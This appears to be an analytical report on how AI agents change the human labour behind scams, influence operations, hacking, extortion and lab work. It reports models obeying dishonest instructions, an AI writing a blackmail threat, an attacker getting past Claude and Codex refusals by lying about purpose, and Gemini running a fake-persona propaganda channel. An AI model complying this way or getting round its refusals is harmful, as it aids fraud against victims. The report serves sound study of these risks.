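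But wages and food are probably a small part of the calculation. OHCHR cites an estimate that the scam industry in the Mekong region, where most of the compounds are, is worth more than $43.8 billion a year. Divided among 300,000 workers, that is about $146,000 each, or $400 a day. If this is roughly right, an organiser should care much more about how much money each conversation brings in than about saving $10 or $20 a day per worker. If agents got 10% more or 10% less money from victims than the workers they replaced, the organiser would gain or lose $40 a day for each worker.

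These figures are uncertain. Sources disagree about what another common estimate, $64 billion a year worldwide, measures. OHCHR calls it profit, UN Geneva (2026) calls it revenue, and The Straits Times' *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* calls it the value of stolen funds and includes gangs that run illegal gambling. But the comparison would hold even with a large error. If the true figure were a quarter as high, each worker would still bring in $100 a day.

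Cheap labour explains why organisers are in no hurry to replace the workers in their compounds, but it wouldn't stop them if agents clearly brought in more money. Organisers can check whether agents do by trying them on a few victims first, which fits the small trials that insiders described.

Captive labour has other costs, including guards, walls and the protection that managers arrange with local officials. Raids could in principle make these costs high enough for operators to give up captive labour, but the compounds have recovered quickly. Interpol officials told The Straits Times that AI lets scam centres expand cheaply, which makes their operators more willing to risk being caught. They expect the centres to evolve rather than disappear. Although AI has made captives easier to replace, it has also made them easier to recruit, because it produces convincing job advertisements in seconds.

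### What a lone operator gains

A scammer working alone does not have the cheap captive labour that compounds use. Without agents, they have to chat with victims themselves, which limits how many they can handle. Agents therefore probably help a lone scammer more than they help a compound, which already has hundreds of people to do the chatting.

The Myanmar division's figures give a rough estimate of how much agents could increase the fraud one person can commit. One person who did a proportionate share of every job would produce 1/300 of the division's fraud, or about $146,000 a year at the average above. If agents did all the chatting as well as the workers do, and needed no checking, that person could produce 1/39 of it, or about $1.1 million a year. The whole division could make the same proportional gain, but only by finding many more specialists.

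Few people could earn the $1.1 million, because they would have to be good at the pitch, run the fake trading site and move the money, jobs that scam operations split among specialists. Moving the money is probably the hardest to do alone, because it tends to require other people's names and accounts. The calculation also leaves out what the operator pays for the model.

Getting a model to chat with victims seems to be less of an obstacle. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-scam dialogues through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The dialogues covered only the stages before the scammer asks for money, when the messages look like those between friends. The filters flagged some of the dialogues, but always for the wrong reason, such as classifying a friendly joke as harassment.

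Gressel and colleagues heard of no fully automated scam, but this is weak evidence about lone operators. Their insiders worked in or around compounds, and someone running agents from home would have had no reason to meet them.

A few people who trust each other may gain more from AI agents than a lone operator or a compound would. One could make the pitch and another could handle the money, while agents chatted with the victims. OHCHR already finds scam operations in single apartments, gated houses and hotels as well as in huge compounds, although it doesn't attribute this to AI.

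## Influence operations run by one person

Before the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency paid staff to pose as ordinary Americans online. According to US Justice Department charges filed in February 2018, the agency employed hundreds of people on a budget of millions of dollars a year. By July 2016, more than 80 of them were working on its American project. Its overall spending exceeded $1.25 million a month that September, according to WBEZ's *Mueller indictment of Russian operatives details playbook of information warfare* (2018).

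Much of the work was writing posts and making images for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) quotes an employee who allegedly boasted that Americans believed fellow Americans had written her posts.

Other staff managed the accounts. They invented personas, ran Facebook groups on both the left and the right, and pushed the agency's content up the search results. WTVR's *See fake social media posts linked to Russia* (2018) describes how they also counted likes, comments and shares, and reviewed their own work. Separate departments handled IT and finance.

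A management group set the strategy. Two of the accused allegedly travelled to the United States in 2014 to gather intelligence. By February 2016 the agency had told its writers to criticise Hillary Clinton and every other candidate except Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump (The Day's *13 Russian suspects indicted for interference in 2016 US election*).

Despite all this labour, the agency's audience on Twitter was narrow. A study cited in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content there in 2016, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, so opinions and votes aren't the only measure of its success.

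### The American patriot

In May 2026, researchers at TrendAI found working files that a Russian speaker had left exposed. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* calls his campaign "Patriot Bait". He had run a Telegram channel alone for five years. It had about 17,000 subscribers and was for supporters of Donald Trump and believers in QAnon, a conspiracy theory that a secret elite controls the government.

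He opened it in February 2021, when Facebook and Twitter were removing many such users. For two years he mostly forwarded posts from two channels that promoted cryptocurrency frauds. From January 2023 he shared links to mainstream news, adding a few QAnon phrases. He began using AI in September 2025, first for images and later for entire posts.

The operator's scripts prompted Google's Gemini to play an American veteran and find the "hidden angle" in a news story. In one case, Gemini presented an NBC report on Trump's talks with Iran as evidence that a secret elite was losing control. He approved posts before they went out, but he could switch this step off.

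He left the system running overnight, probably while he slept, and found that it had posted every 20 minutes and that Russian slang had slipped into the English. He complained to Gemini, which changed the schedule. The veteran now posted nothing from 3:00 to 6:00 Eastern time, said good morning at 7:00 and posted most between 11:00 and 16:00.

Gemini also did the work of an IT department. In one 16-hour session, it moved the operator's server, fixed code and tested 40 AI service access keys that were most likely stolen. He chose the audience and persona, and noticed when something had gone wrong.

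He used the political content for fraud, and called his subscribers "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to cheat. Trend Micro found 1,317 messages that mentioned Russia, Ukraine or related terms, and none argued for Russia's interests. He offered subscribers a cryptocurrency wallet that gave him control of their computers. He also built a chatbot that awarded military-sounding ranks to users who recruited others, though it was broken when the researchers examined it. He asked Gemini how much he could earn by manipulating a token's price once the bot had 5,000 active users.

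His known gains are small. He emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets, hacked at least one company and cracked 29 website administrators' accounts. Blockchain records indicate that his own token brought in no meaningful returns before the scheme was disrupted. His costs were close to zero because he ran the models with stolen keys.

Trend Micro concludes that one person can now automate work that used to take writers, social media managers, IT workers and malware programmers. This describes the tasks fairly, but the man had already run the channel alone for more than four years without AI, because forwarding other people's posts takes little time. Trend Micro gives no subscriber count from before September 2025, so it isn't clear that AI brought him any of his 17,000 subscribers.

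Anthropic found another lone propagandist in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh. This person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to invent Bengali-language news favouring the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A program requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in total. Another script scheduled YouTube videos well in advance. Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels but found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels.

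### Many personas that talk back

The Telegram fraudster and the propagandist in Bangladesh used AI mostly to publish. Schroeder and colleagues worry about AI agents that also hold conversations, each posing as a different person. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

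Each of these abilities would replace some of the Internet Research Agency's labour. An agent with a memory can refer to last week's argument, which makes its persona seem more like a real person. Agents that vary their wording and timing are harder for platforms to detect than accounts that post copies of the same text. Agents can also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that get the best response, as the agency's analysts did more slowly.

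A crowd of agreeing personas could move opinion even if none of them argued well, because people judge what is true or acceptable partly by what others around them seem to think. The personas also make the crowd's judgement less informative, since that judgement is valuable only if members form their views independently. If one operator controls 30 of the 100 accounts in a discussion, those 30 opinions contain no more information than one.

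A small calculation suggests where this would be easiest. Suppose that *n* real people in a discussion are evenly split, and everyone comments once. To make a share *s* of the comments favour one side, an operator needs

*f* = *n*(2*s* − 1) / (2(1 − *s*))

fake personas. For an apparent majority of 60%, *f* is a quarter of *n*. A local group with 40 active members would take ten personas, which one patient person could manage by hand. A national debate with 100,000 participants would take 25,000, far more than the agency's 80 staff could have kept up convincingly. Agents could do the writing for all 25,000, but each persona would still need an account that the platform hadn't removed.

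Schroeder and colleagues' argument about AI swarms is mostly a forecast. They write that one adversary "could operate thousands of AI personas", and they call their claims about harm to democracy conditional. The developments they report as already observed are more limited, and none is a swarm under their definition. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory settings. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that future AI models will learn from them.

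The closest case in Anthropic's 2026 report is an Istanbul technology company that sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The company used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and made each one look normal for a while before using it. The accounts mainly inflated figures such as views and likes. For example, someone requested a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had spread to real communities.

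Another network, with about 70 fake news sites, adjusted the tone of its articles for different regions, as a swarm of AI agents would. But in September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which helped expose it.

### AI against champion debaters

There is much stronger evidence that AI can persuade people once they are in a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

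In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI model or a person arguing for it, then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

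| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their old conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

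In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better (*R*² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (0.75).

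This result complicates the swarm argument. An agent posing as a retired plumber can't plausibly send 294 words in under a second, and participants found AI more human-like when its messages were short and came slowly. A convincing fake persona would therefore probably have to give up the speed and length that made AI better than the experts. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion, and one operator could run thousands of such personas.

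The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations.

### Getting anyone to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and earned about £12 an hour. A website matched them with a persuader, and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. A propagandist has to find strangers who will give that much attention without pay.

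If an operator approaches *N* people, a share *c* of them have a full conversation, and each conversation shifts opinion by *e* points, the total shift is *N* × *c* × *e*. Replacing a human debater with AI raises *e* from 8.3 to 12.9 points, or by 55%. If the operator approaches 10,000 people and 1% of them stay to talk, a human debater would need about 23 hours to hold those 100 conversations one at a time, while agents could hold them all at once. But neither can persuade the 9,900 people who don't reply.

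Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point, noting that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that serves as a rough natural experiment. Someone linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and six accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 from an account with 827. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but one model wrote them all at the same time, so the quality of the writing can hardly explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

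The sceptical case is that propagandists were seldom short of text. The Telegram fraudster forwarded other people's posts for years. Even with ChatGPT available, a Russian-linked campaign filled a fake research institute's website mostly with copied articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked came from elsewhere on the internet.

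OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest impact) to 6. Category 1 campaigns stay on one platform and don't spread. Category 4 campaigns have reached mainstream media. The last row of the table combines two groups of accounts from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

| Campaign | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|
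| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some articles on Argentinian news sites | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian commentary on African politics | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page and almost none on three others, but articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Rybar | 57 to more than 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | High 3 |
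| Fake research institute | Few views of its posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Chinese posts about American data centres, technology and tariffs | Little or no reaction | 1 |

These results mostly support the sceptics. The two highest-rated campaigns earned their ratings by placing articles on real news sites, while their social media posts attracted little interest. Rybar already had 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel.

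OpenAI mostly sees its own users, though, and bans those it catches running campaigns, which may stop some campaigns before they grow. The table would also omit any persona that everyone took for a real person. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believed it.

People who already have an audience may benefit most from AI. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users produced material for Russian state media. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Anthropic says they produced as much as a team of trained editorial staff normally would. These users didn't have to find readers because the outlets already had them. However, the one Telegram post with a published view count got only about 2,000 views.

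Large organisations also still use many people to run influence operations. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" that used Chinese open-weight models but still had at least hundreds of workers and thousands of fake accounts. One of their campaigns attacked Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The posts that OpenAI could find typically got no reaction on X, and the campaign's most popular image on the art site Pixiv got 108 views. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

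Some harmful campaigns don't need a large audience. The same user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguing on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies and created dozens of accounts that imitated his. By late November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the reason. AI agents can easily write thousands of complaints, which would be tedious work for a human team, and only the platform's moderators or their software have to read them.

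## Tasks that still need other people

In October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 South Korean organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf courses. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes these as the country's first arrests in a large AI-assisted hacking case. The police said that individuals outside professional hacking groups can now attack on a large scale with AI's help, according to Segye Ilbo's *비전공자가 AI로 골프장 등 개인정보 820만건 탈취에 협박까지*, but the individual in this case had six accomplices.

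### What the six accomplices did

The alleged leader, who is 32, did the hacking. He had studied art and sport and taught himself to hack from blogs and YouTube videos, but he had also worked for a security company from 2019 to 2022, testing clients' defences. He started in September 2025 with an ordinary program that scans websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026 he began using an AI coding agent and ARTEX, the attack program the FBI later warned about. He broke into 60 organisations in the next 44 days, according to *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026).

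He had managed only about 30 in the previous twelve months, so his pace had increased roughly sixteenfold. Police say he also began attacking a wider range of targets indiscriminately, which may explain some of the increase.

The others worked on getting the victims to pay. The gang sent emails threatening to publish the stolen data, and callers then phoned or texted employees to pressure them. An accomplice recruited the callers by advertising easy, paid, half-minute calls on Telegram, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Someone who answered the advertisement might not have known what the calls were for, but they would have known by the end of the first one, which makes them an accomplice even if nobody had trusted them with much.

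Software can probably make a thirty-second phone call in a convincing voice, so the leader's use of human callers doesn't prove that AI agents couldn't have done this work. He also had callers before he had agents, since police began catching the callers in July. He went on breaking into companies until 13 October, by which time police had caught all six accomplices. They weren't in custody, so some may have kept helping him. But the busiest part of the campaign may have been closer to one man's work than the number of suspects suggests.

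He still had reasons to want a group, since a phone call is harder to ignore than an email and the callers took risks in his place. Investigators caught the callers first and identified him by tracing the victims' server logs (Antipov, 2026, *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер*).

The gang's extortion seems to have lagged behind its hacking. 정's *AI로 해킹하고 "돈 내놔라"…개인정보 '820만 건' 털었다* reports that the gang demanded cryptocurrency worth 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 organisations, or about $7,200 each. The police mention no demands to the other 50 or so. It isn't clear that anyone paid. A subheading in Segye Ilbo says the gang extorted 300 million won, but its article mentions only demands. Segye Ilbo's *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* adds that police were still checking whether any victims had paid without reporting it.

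### Turning stolen data into money

In a separate series of attacks that autumn, someone broke into several South Korean banks and exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 Shinhan Bank customers. Investigators found traces of ARTEX there too, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). But to profit from the data, the thief has to sell it or use it to cheat or blackmail somebody.

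The proceeds of fraud often end up in a bank account, where the bank can freeze them. Criminals therefore use *money mules*, people who receive stolen money in accounts in their own names and then send it on or withdraw it as cash. An AI agent can work out how to split the money and write to the mules, but it can't be the account holder.

A money mule is an unwitting helper if they believe they are processing payments for a foreign employer, and an accomplice if they know the money is stolen and keep a share. An operator can also buy access to a ready-made account, which is a purchased service, but somebody had to open that account first.

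Extortion in cryptocurrency avoids part of this problem because the victim buys the currency, passes the exchange's identity checks and sends the payment. The operator can spend some of it directly, for example on servers, and needs outside help only to turn the rest into ordinary money. A lone extortionist with modest ambitions may therefore need no mules, just an exchange or broker willing to take the coins.

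Stealing from other people's accounts takes far more labour. Between May 2022 and April 2026, a ring of 32 people in South Korea and abroad stole 48.4 billion won (about $37 million) and tried to steal another 25 billion, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *BTS 정국 등 노린 중국 해킹조직, 개인정보로 유심 개통 484억 탈취*. They hacked 22 websites for personal data, then copied victims' SIM cards, the chips that tie a phone to its number, so that verification texts reached the ring's own phones. They mainly targeted people who had died or who would struggle to respond, such as prisoners and conscripts.

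The Asia Business Daily's *Hundreds of Billions Stolen with Twin USIMs* describes how a criminal group divided its work. The leaders hacked websites, broke into accounts and forged identity documents. Members inside South Korea copied SIM cards, activated phones and received verification texts. Both the leaders and the members in South Korea laundered money.

KBS World's *Group Arrested on Suspicion of Stealing Personal Info* reports that by August 2025, police had traced 39 billion won of the thefts to only 16 victims, or around $1.8 million each. The ring already had more personal data than it could use, but it lacked ways to get past each rich victim's identity checks. A ring like this would gain little from an agent that could break into a thousand more websites.

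The money became easier to move once it had left the victims' accounts. In August 2026, a Seoul court sentenced one of the leaders to 20 years in prison. The court found that much of the money had gone to his cryptocurrency wallet and that he or others had exchanged part of it, according to Seoul Shinmun's *대기업 회장·BTS ‘380억 해킹’… 중국인 총책 징역 20년* (2026).

Buying services doesn't necessarily make a group small either. Infosecurity Magazine's *South Korea Takes Down Fraudulent Online Trading Network Used to Extort $6.3M* describes a fraud in which one organisation developed fake trading software and another rented it. The developers used generative AI to work faster, yet police still arrested 32 people and took down 125 of the fake platforms.

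### Identity checks, equipment and parcels

The SIM-card ring forged identity cards and activated 118 phones in its victims' names. An agent can produce a picture of an identity card, which may be enough to pass an online check, but a check at a shop counter requires a physical card and a person who resembles the photograph. Anyone who presents a forged card knows that something is wrong, so this job usually needs an accomplice.

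Some frauds also depend on equipment located in a particular country. OECD's *AI-Assisted Crackdown on Phone Number Spoofing Reduces Phishing Scams in South Korea* (June 2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, described a police operation against relay stations that disguised the numbers scammers were calling from. Police seized 5,580 devices and arrested 84 suspects, or one suspect for every 66 devices. Agents could make the calls, but someone would still have to rent the rooms and plug in the devices. That person could be an unwitting helper who thinks the devices are ordinary telecoms equipment.

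Moving physical goods also takes other people. Someone with a stolen credit card can have an agent order a hundred laptops, but the laptops need delivery addresses and people to receive them. A courier company will carry them as a purchased service. People who repack parcels at home for what they think is a mail-order business are unwitting helpers, and a dealer who buys the laptops knowing they are stolen is an accomplice. An operator who steals software or game credits does not need any of these people.

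### Fewer people per crime and more money mules

Suppose a fraud operation employs 50 people and agents can do 90% of the work. The other 10% still needs five people, three of them money mules. If agents then make the operation ten times larger and the human work grows in proportion, it needs 50 people again.

| | Before agents | With agents, same size | With agents, ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
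| Amount of fraud | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Money mules | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Other people | 47 | 2 | 20 |
| All people | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| People per unit of fraud | 50 | 5 | 5 |

In general, if an operation used to need *N* people, agents can't do a share *s* of the work, and the operation grows by a factor *g*, it will need

*N* × *s* × *g* people.

The headcount returns to its original level when *g* reaches 1/*s*, which is ten in this example. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, the program can never run more than ten times as fast.

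In the last column, the number of people per unit of fraud has dropped by 90% while the number of mules has risen tenfold. If the organiser could find only 12 mules, the operation would stop growing at four times its original size, with 20 people, however many more victims the agents could cheat.

The share *s* can change, though. Mules limit how much money an operation can move, so an extortionist who is paid in cryptocurrency may have a much smaller *s* than a fraudster who relies on bank transfers. Banks can also raise *s* by closing mules' accounts sooner, since each mule then moves less money. If agents expand bank fraud, mule recruitment should rise even as fewer people work in offices writing to victims.

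### People inside the target

Some crimes need an employee of the victim, such as a bank clerk who approves a transfer or a guard who leaves a door unlocked. A corrupt insider knows they are helping with something illegal, so they are an accomplice. An agent can search for employees who might be short of money and write to all of them, but any of them can refuse or show the message to their employer. Writing to 500 employees instead of one makes it more likely that somebody agrees, but also that somebody reports it.

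An agent can also trick an employee into helping unwittingly, for example by posing as a colleague who has forgotten a password. Krook suggests that agents might go further and use persuasion or blackmail to bring people into a crime, citing an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. Such an experiment is evidence that a model can write a threat, but not that a frightened employee would obey it and keep quiet.

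Hacking can make an insider unnecessary. The SIM-card ring got its customer data from hacked websites, whereas another gang might have bribed someone at a phone company for it. Better hacking agents should reduce the demand for insiders who are needed mainly for their passwords. But hacking has limits. Experts quoted by The Korea Times said the attackers of the South Korean banks had targeted less secure supporting networks rather than the core banking systems. Hacking is even less useful when a crime requires an insider to do something by hand.

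### Strangers who run errands for an agent

Krook imagines an agent that hires gig workers and could hide its plan from them by dividing it into errands and giving each one to a different person. In his example of a terrorist attack, the errands include shopping, renting storage space and buying tickets to a sports event. Each errand is legal by itself, and no worker sees enough to guess the plan. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* adds errands that would help fraudsters, such as photographing a building, collecting a package or registering a company.

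English law calls someone used in this way an *innocent agent*. Krook explains the idea with the case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, and his wife was not guilty even though she had carried out the fatal act.

Criminals already recruit people without telling them much. Conti hid its business from some of its staff, and the South Korean extortionists' advertisement promised easy phone calls without mentioning blackmail. An agent would mainly add volume, since one operator could brief and pay hundreds of strangers at once. It could also replace the human recruiter, who in the South Korean case was an accomplice and presumably knew more than the callers. For a lone operator, replacing the recruiter matters more than the added volume, because recruiting strangers used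 to take either a trusted partner or a lot of the operator's own time.

But many jobs reveal their purpose to the worker. Someone can collect a parcel without learning what it is for, but a person who has to read out a threat learns the purpose immediately, and a money mule learns it when the bank freezes their account. The more useful an errand is to a criminal, the less likely it is to look innocent to the person doing it. Krook accepts that a worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may be guilty through wilful ignorance, and he would make workers liable for commonly known risks even without intent.

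Dividing a plan into small errands also involves more people. Suppose an operator has five accomplices, each with a 2% chance of exposing the plan within a year. The operator replaces them with 25 unwitting helpers, each with a 0.4% chance of noticing something odd and reporting it. The chance that somebody goes to the police is just under 10% either way. The operator still benefits, because a helper can describe only one errand, while an accomplice can testify about the whole plan. But a gig-work site may keep records of who posted the job and how they paid.

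There is little sign yet that agents hire people for crimes. Despite its headline, Help Net Security describes only ordinary tasks on RentAHuman, such as delivering items and attending meetings. Krook mentions that some users call the site a scam. Strangers also arrive late, misunderstand instructions and fail to turn up, so a plan that depends on 25 coordinated errands can easily fail even if nobody becomes suspicious.

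### Laboratory work

Making biological weapons requires people with laboratory skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI models could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025.

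The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose safety classifiers they had switched off. These classifiers normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 participants had the internet without AI. Everyone had to work without instructions or help from anyone else. Their tasks modelled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

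Only four of the participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

Participants with AI did slightly better on individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Participants with AI also got further on most of the intermediate steps.

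Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may teach manual techniques better than reading about them. The models also made mistakes that a beginner couldn't easily spot, such as recommending the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

The experiment was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

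The study by Hong and colleagues can't show what newer models would do. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Later models may make fewer errors with sequences and give better advice from photographs. Participants also had to think of the right questions to ask a chatbot, whereas an agent could plan the work, keep track of it and perhaps operate automated equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with these added capabilities.

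A lone novice would face further obstacles outside the experiment. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the stages into a complete project. Someone starting from nothing would have to buy equipment and materials, or pay a commercial laboratory to do part of the work, and the sellers may ask what the order is for. Any technician who did the work would be either an accomplice or an unwitting helper who had been lied to.

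Still, nine beginners completed the core tasks alone, five of them without AI. Trained biologists would presumably have done much better, and a shortage of willing colleagues could matter more for them than a shortage of skill. Hong and colleagues didn't test trained biologists. They also didn't compare people working alone with people working in teams, so their results can't show whether an AI model could replace a laboratory partner.

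## Whether AI agents refuse where an accomplice might

A person asked to help an operator can say no, drop out halfway or go to the police. AI agents sometimes refuse too. Whether their refusals protect anyone depends on how often they refuse and how much each refusal hinders the operator.

### Cheating for a few cents

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models respond to dishonest orders. The work comprised 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*). The first studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported.

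About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they had to write a rule telling a program what to report for each number, about 75% were honest. Only about 15% were honest when they could turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" and leave the program to work out the rest. The dial let people cheat without spelling out the lie, as they had to when writing a rule.

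This could matter for people undecided about committing a crime, since giving an agent a vague order may trouble their conscience less than committing the crime themselves. Katyal made a similar point about the getaway driver. It matters less for someone like BOSSAI's operator, who had already built a system for attacking hundreds of organisations.

Köbis and colleagues then tested obedience by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a model. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. When told to be honest, the human agents and OpenAI's GPT-4 both complied over 96% of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%.

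The gap persisted in a second task, in which participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income for tax. The tax was 35% of the declared income and went to the Red Cross. People obeyed 26% of the fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4 obeyed 61%. The gap in the die-roll task also remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for models and gave models the ones meant for people.

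The people giving the instructions didn't ask models to cheat much more than they asked human agents to. In the tax task they wanted models to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%, and in the die-roll task there was no clear difference. Most of the extra dishonesty therefore came from the models' obedience.

The researchers repeated the die-roll test with three newer models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the fully dishonest instructions, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

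Köbis and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the instructions. One version reminded the model that dishonesty is unfair, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the last prohibited misreporting outright. They put each warning either in the system message, which a developer or business normally writes, or at the end of the user's instructions. The prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best, cutting the odds that a model would obey by about 99% in the die-roll task and 94% in the tax task. The general reminder was less effective, though it would be far easier to use because nobody can write a prohibition in advance for every kind of cheating.

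A criminal using an AI agent writes the user's instructions and won't add a prohibition to them. A company that runs the model on its own servers could add one automatically, as the researchers did. Someone running an open-weight model at home controls both the user's instructions and any automatic additions, so they can leave the prohibition out.

These results are a poor guide to how often people or models would help with a serious crime. Only a few cents were at stake, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the models only had to report numbers, without tools. The models also obeyed less often in the tax task, where cheating took money from a charity, so they might refuse more often still if asked to blackmail a hospital, and people presumably would too. The human agents were strangers whom researchers had assigned to the task, whereas the organiser of a crime approaches people who seem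 likely to agree.

Operators can also choose which model to use. In another study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one if it was a machine.

### Refusals in real crimes

The OALABS logs cover more than 1,000 sessions in which an inexperienced attacker used Claude and Codex to break into companies. Help Net Security reports that Claude flagged only nine policy violations and Codex only one. In most of those cases the attacker still got what he wanted, usually by lying about the purpose of the work.

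Ten objections in 1,000 sessions do not mean that the models refused about 1% of harmful requests. Some sessions had nothing to do with crime (in one, the attacker wanted help with his CV), and others may have contained dozens of harmful requests.

Most of the objections came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. Both models often recognised that a genuine security test wouldn't involve selling the data. HEAL Security adds that the models tended to refuse when the targets were individuals and families. Even so, the attacker eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling the data.

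This pattern makes sense if refusal depends on how much a request reveals about its purpose. A scan for weak points looks the same whether a company or a thief ordered it, but a plan to sell customers' records has few innocent explanations. A human accomplice may likewise become suspicious only when the stolen goods appear. But the accomplice would then look back on everything they had done, while a model in a new session may have no record of its earlier work.

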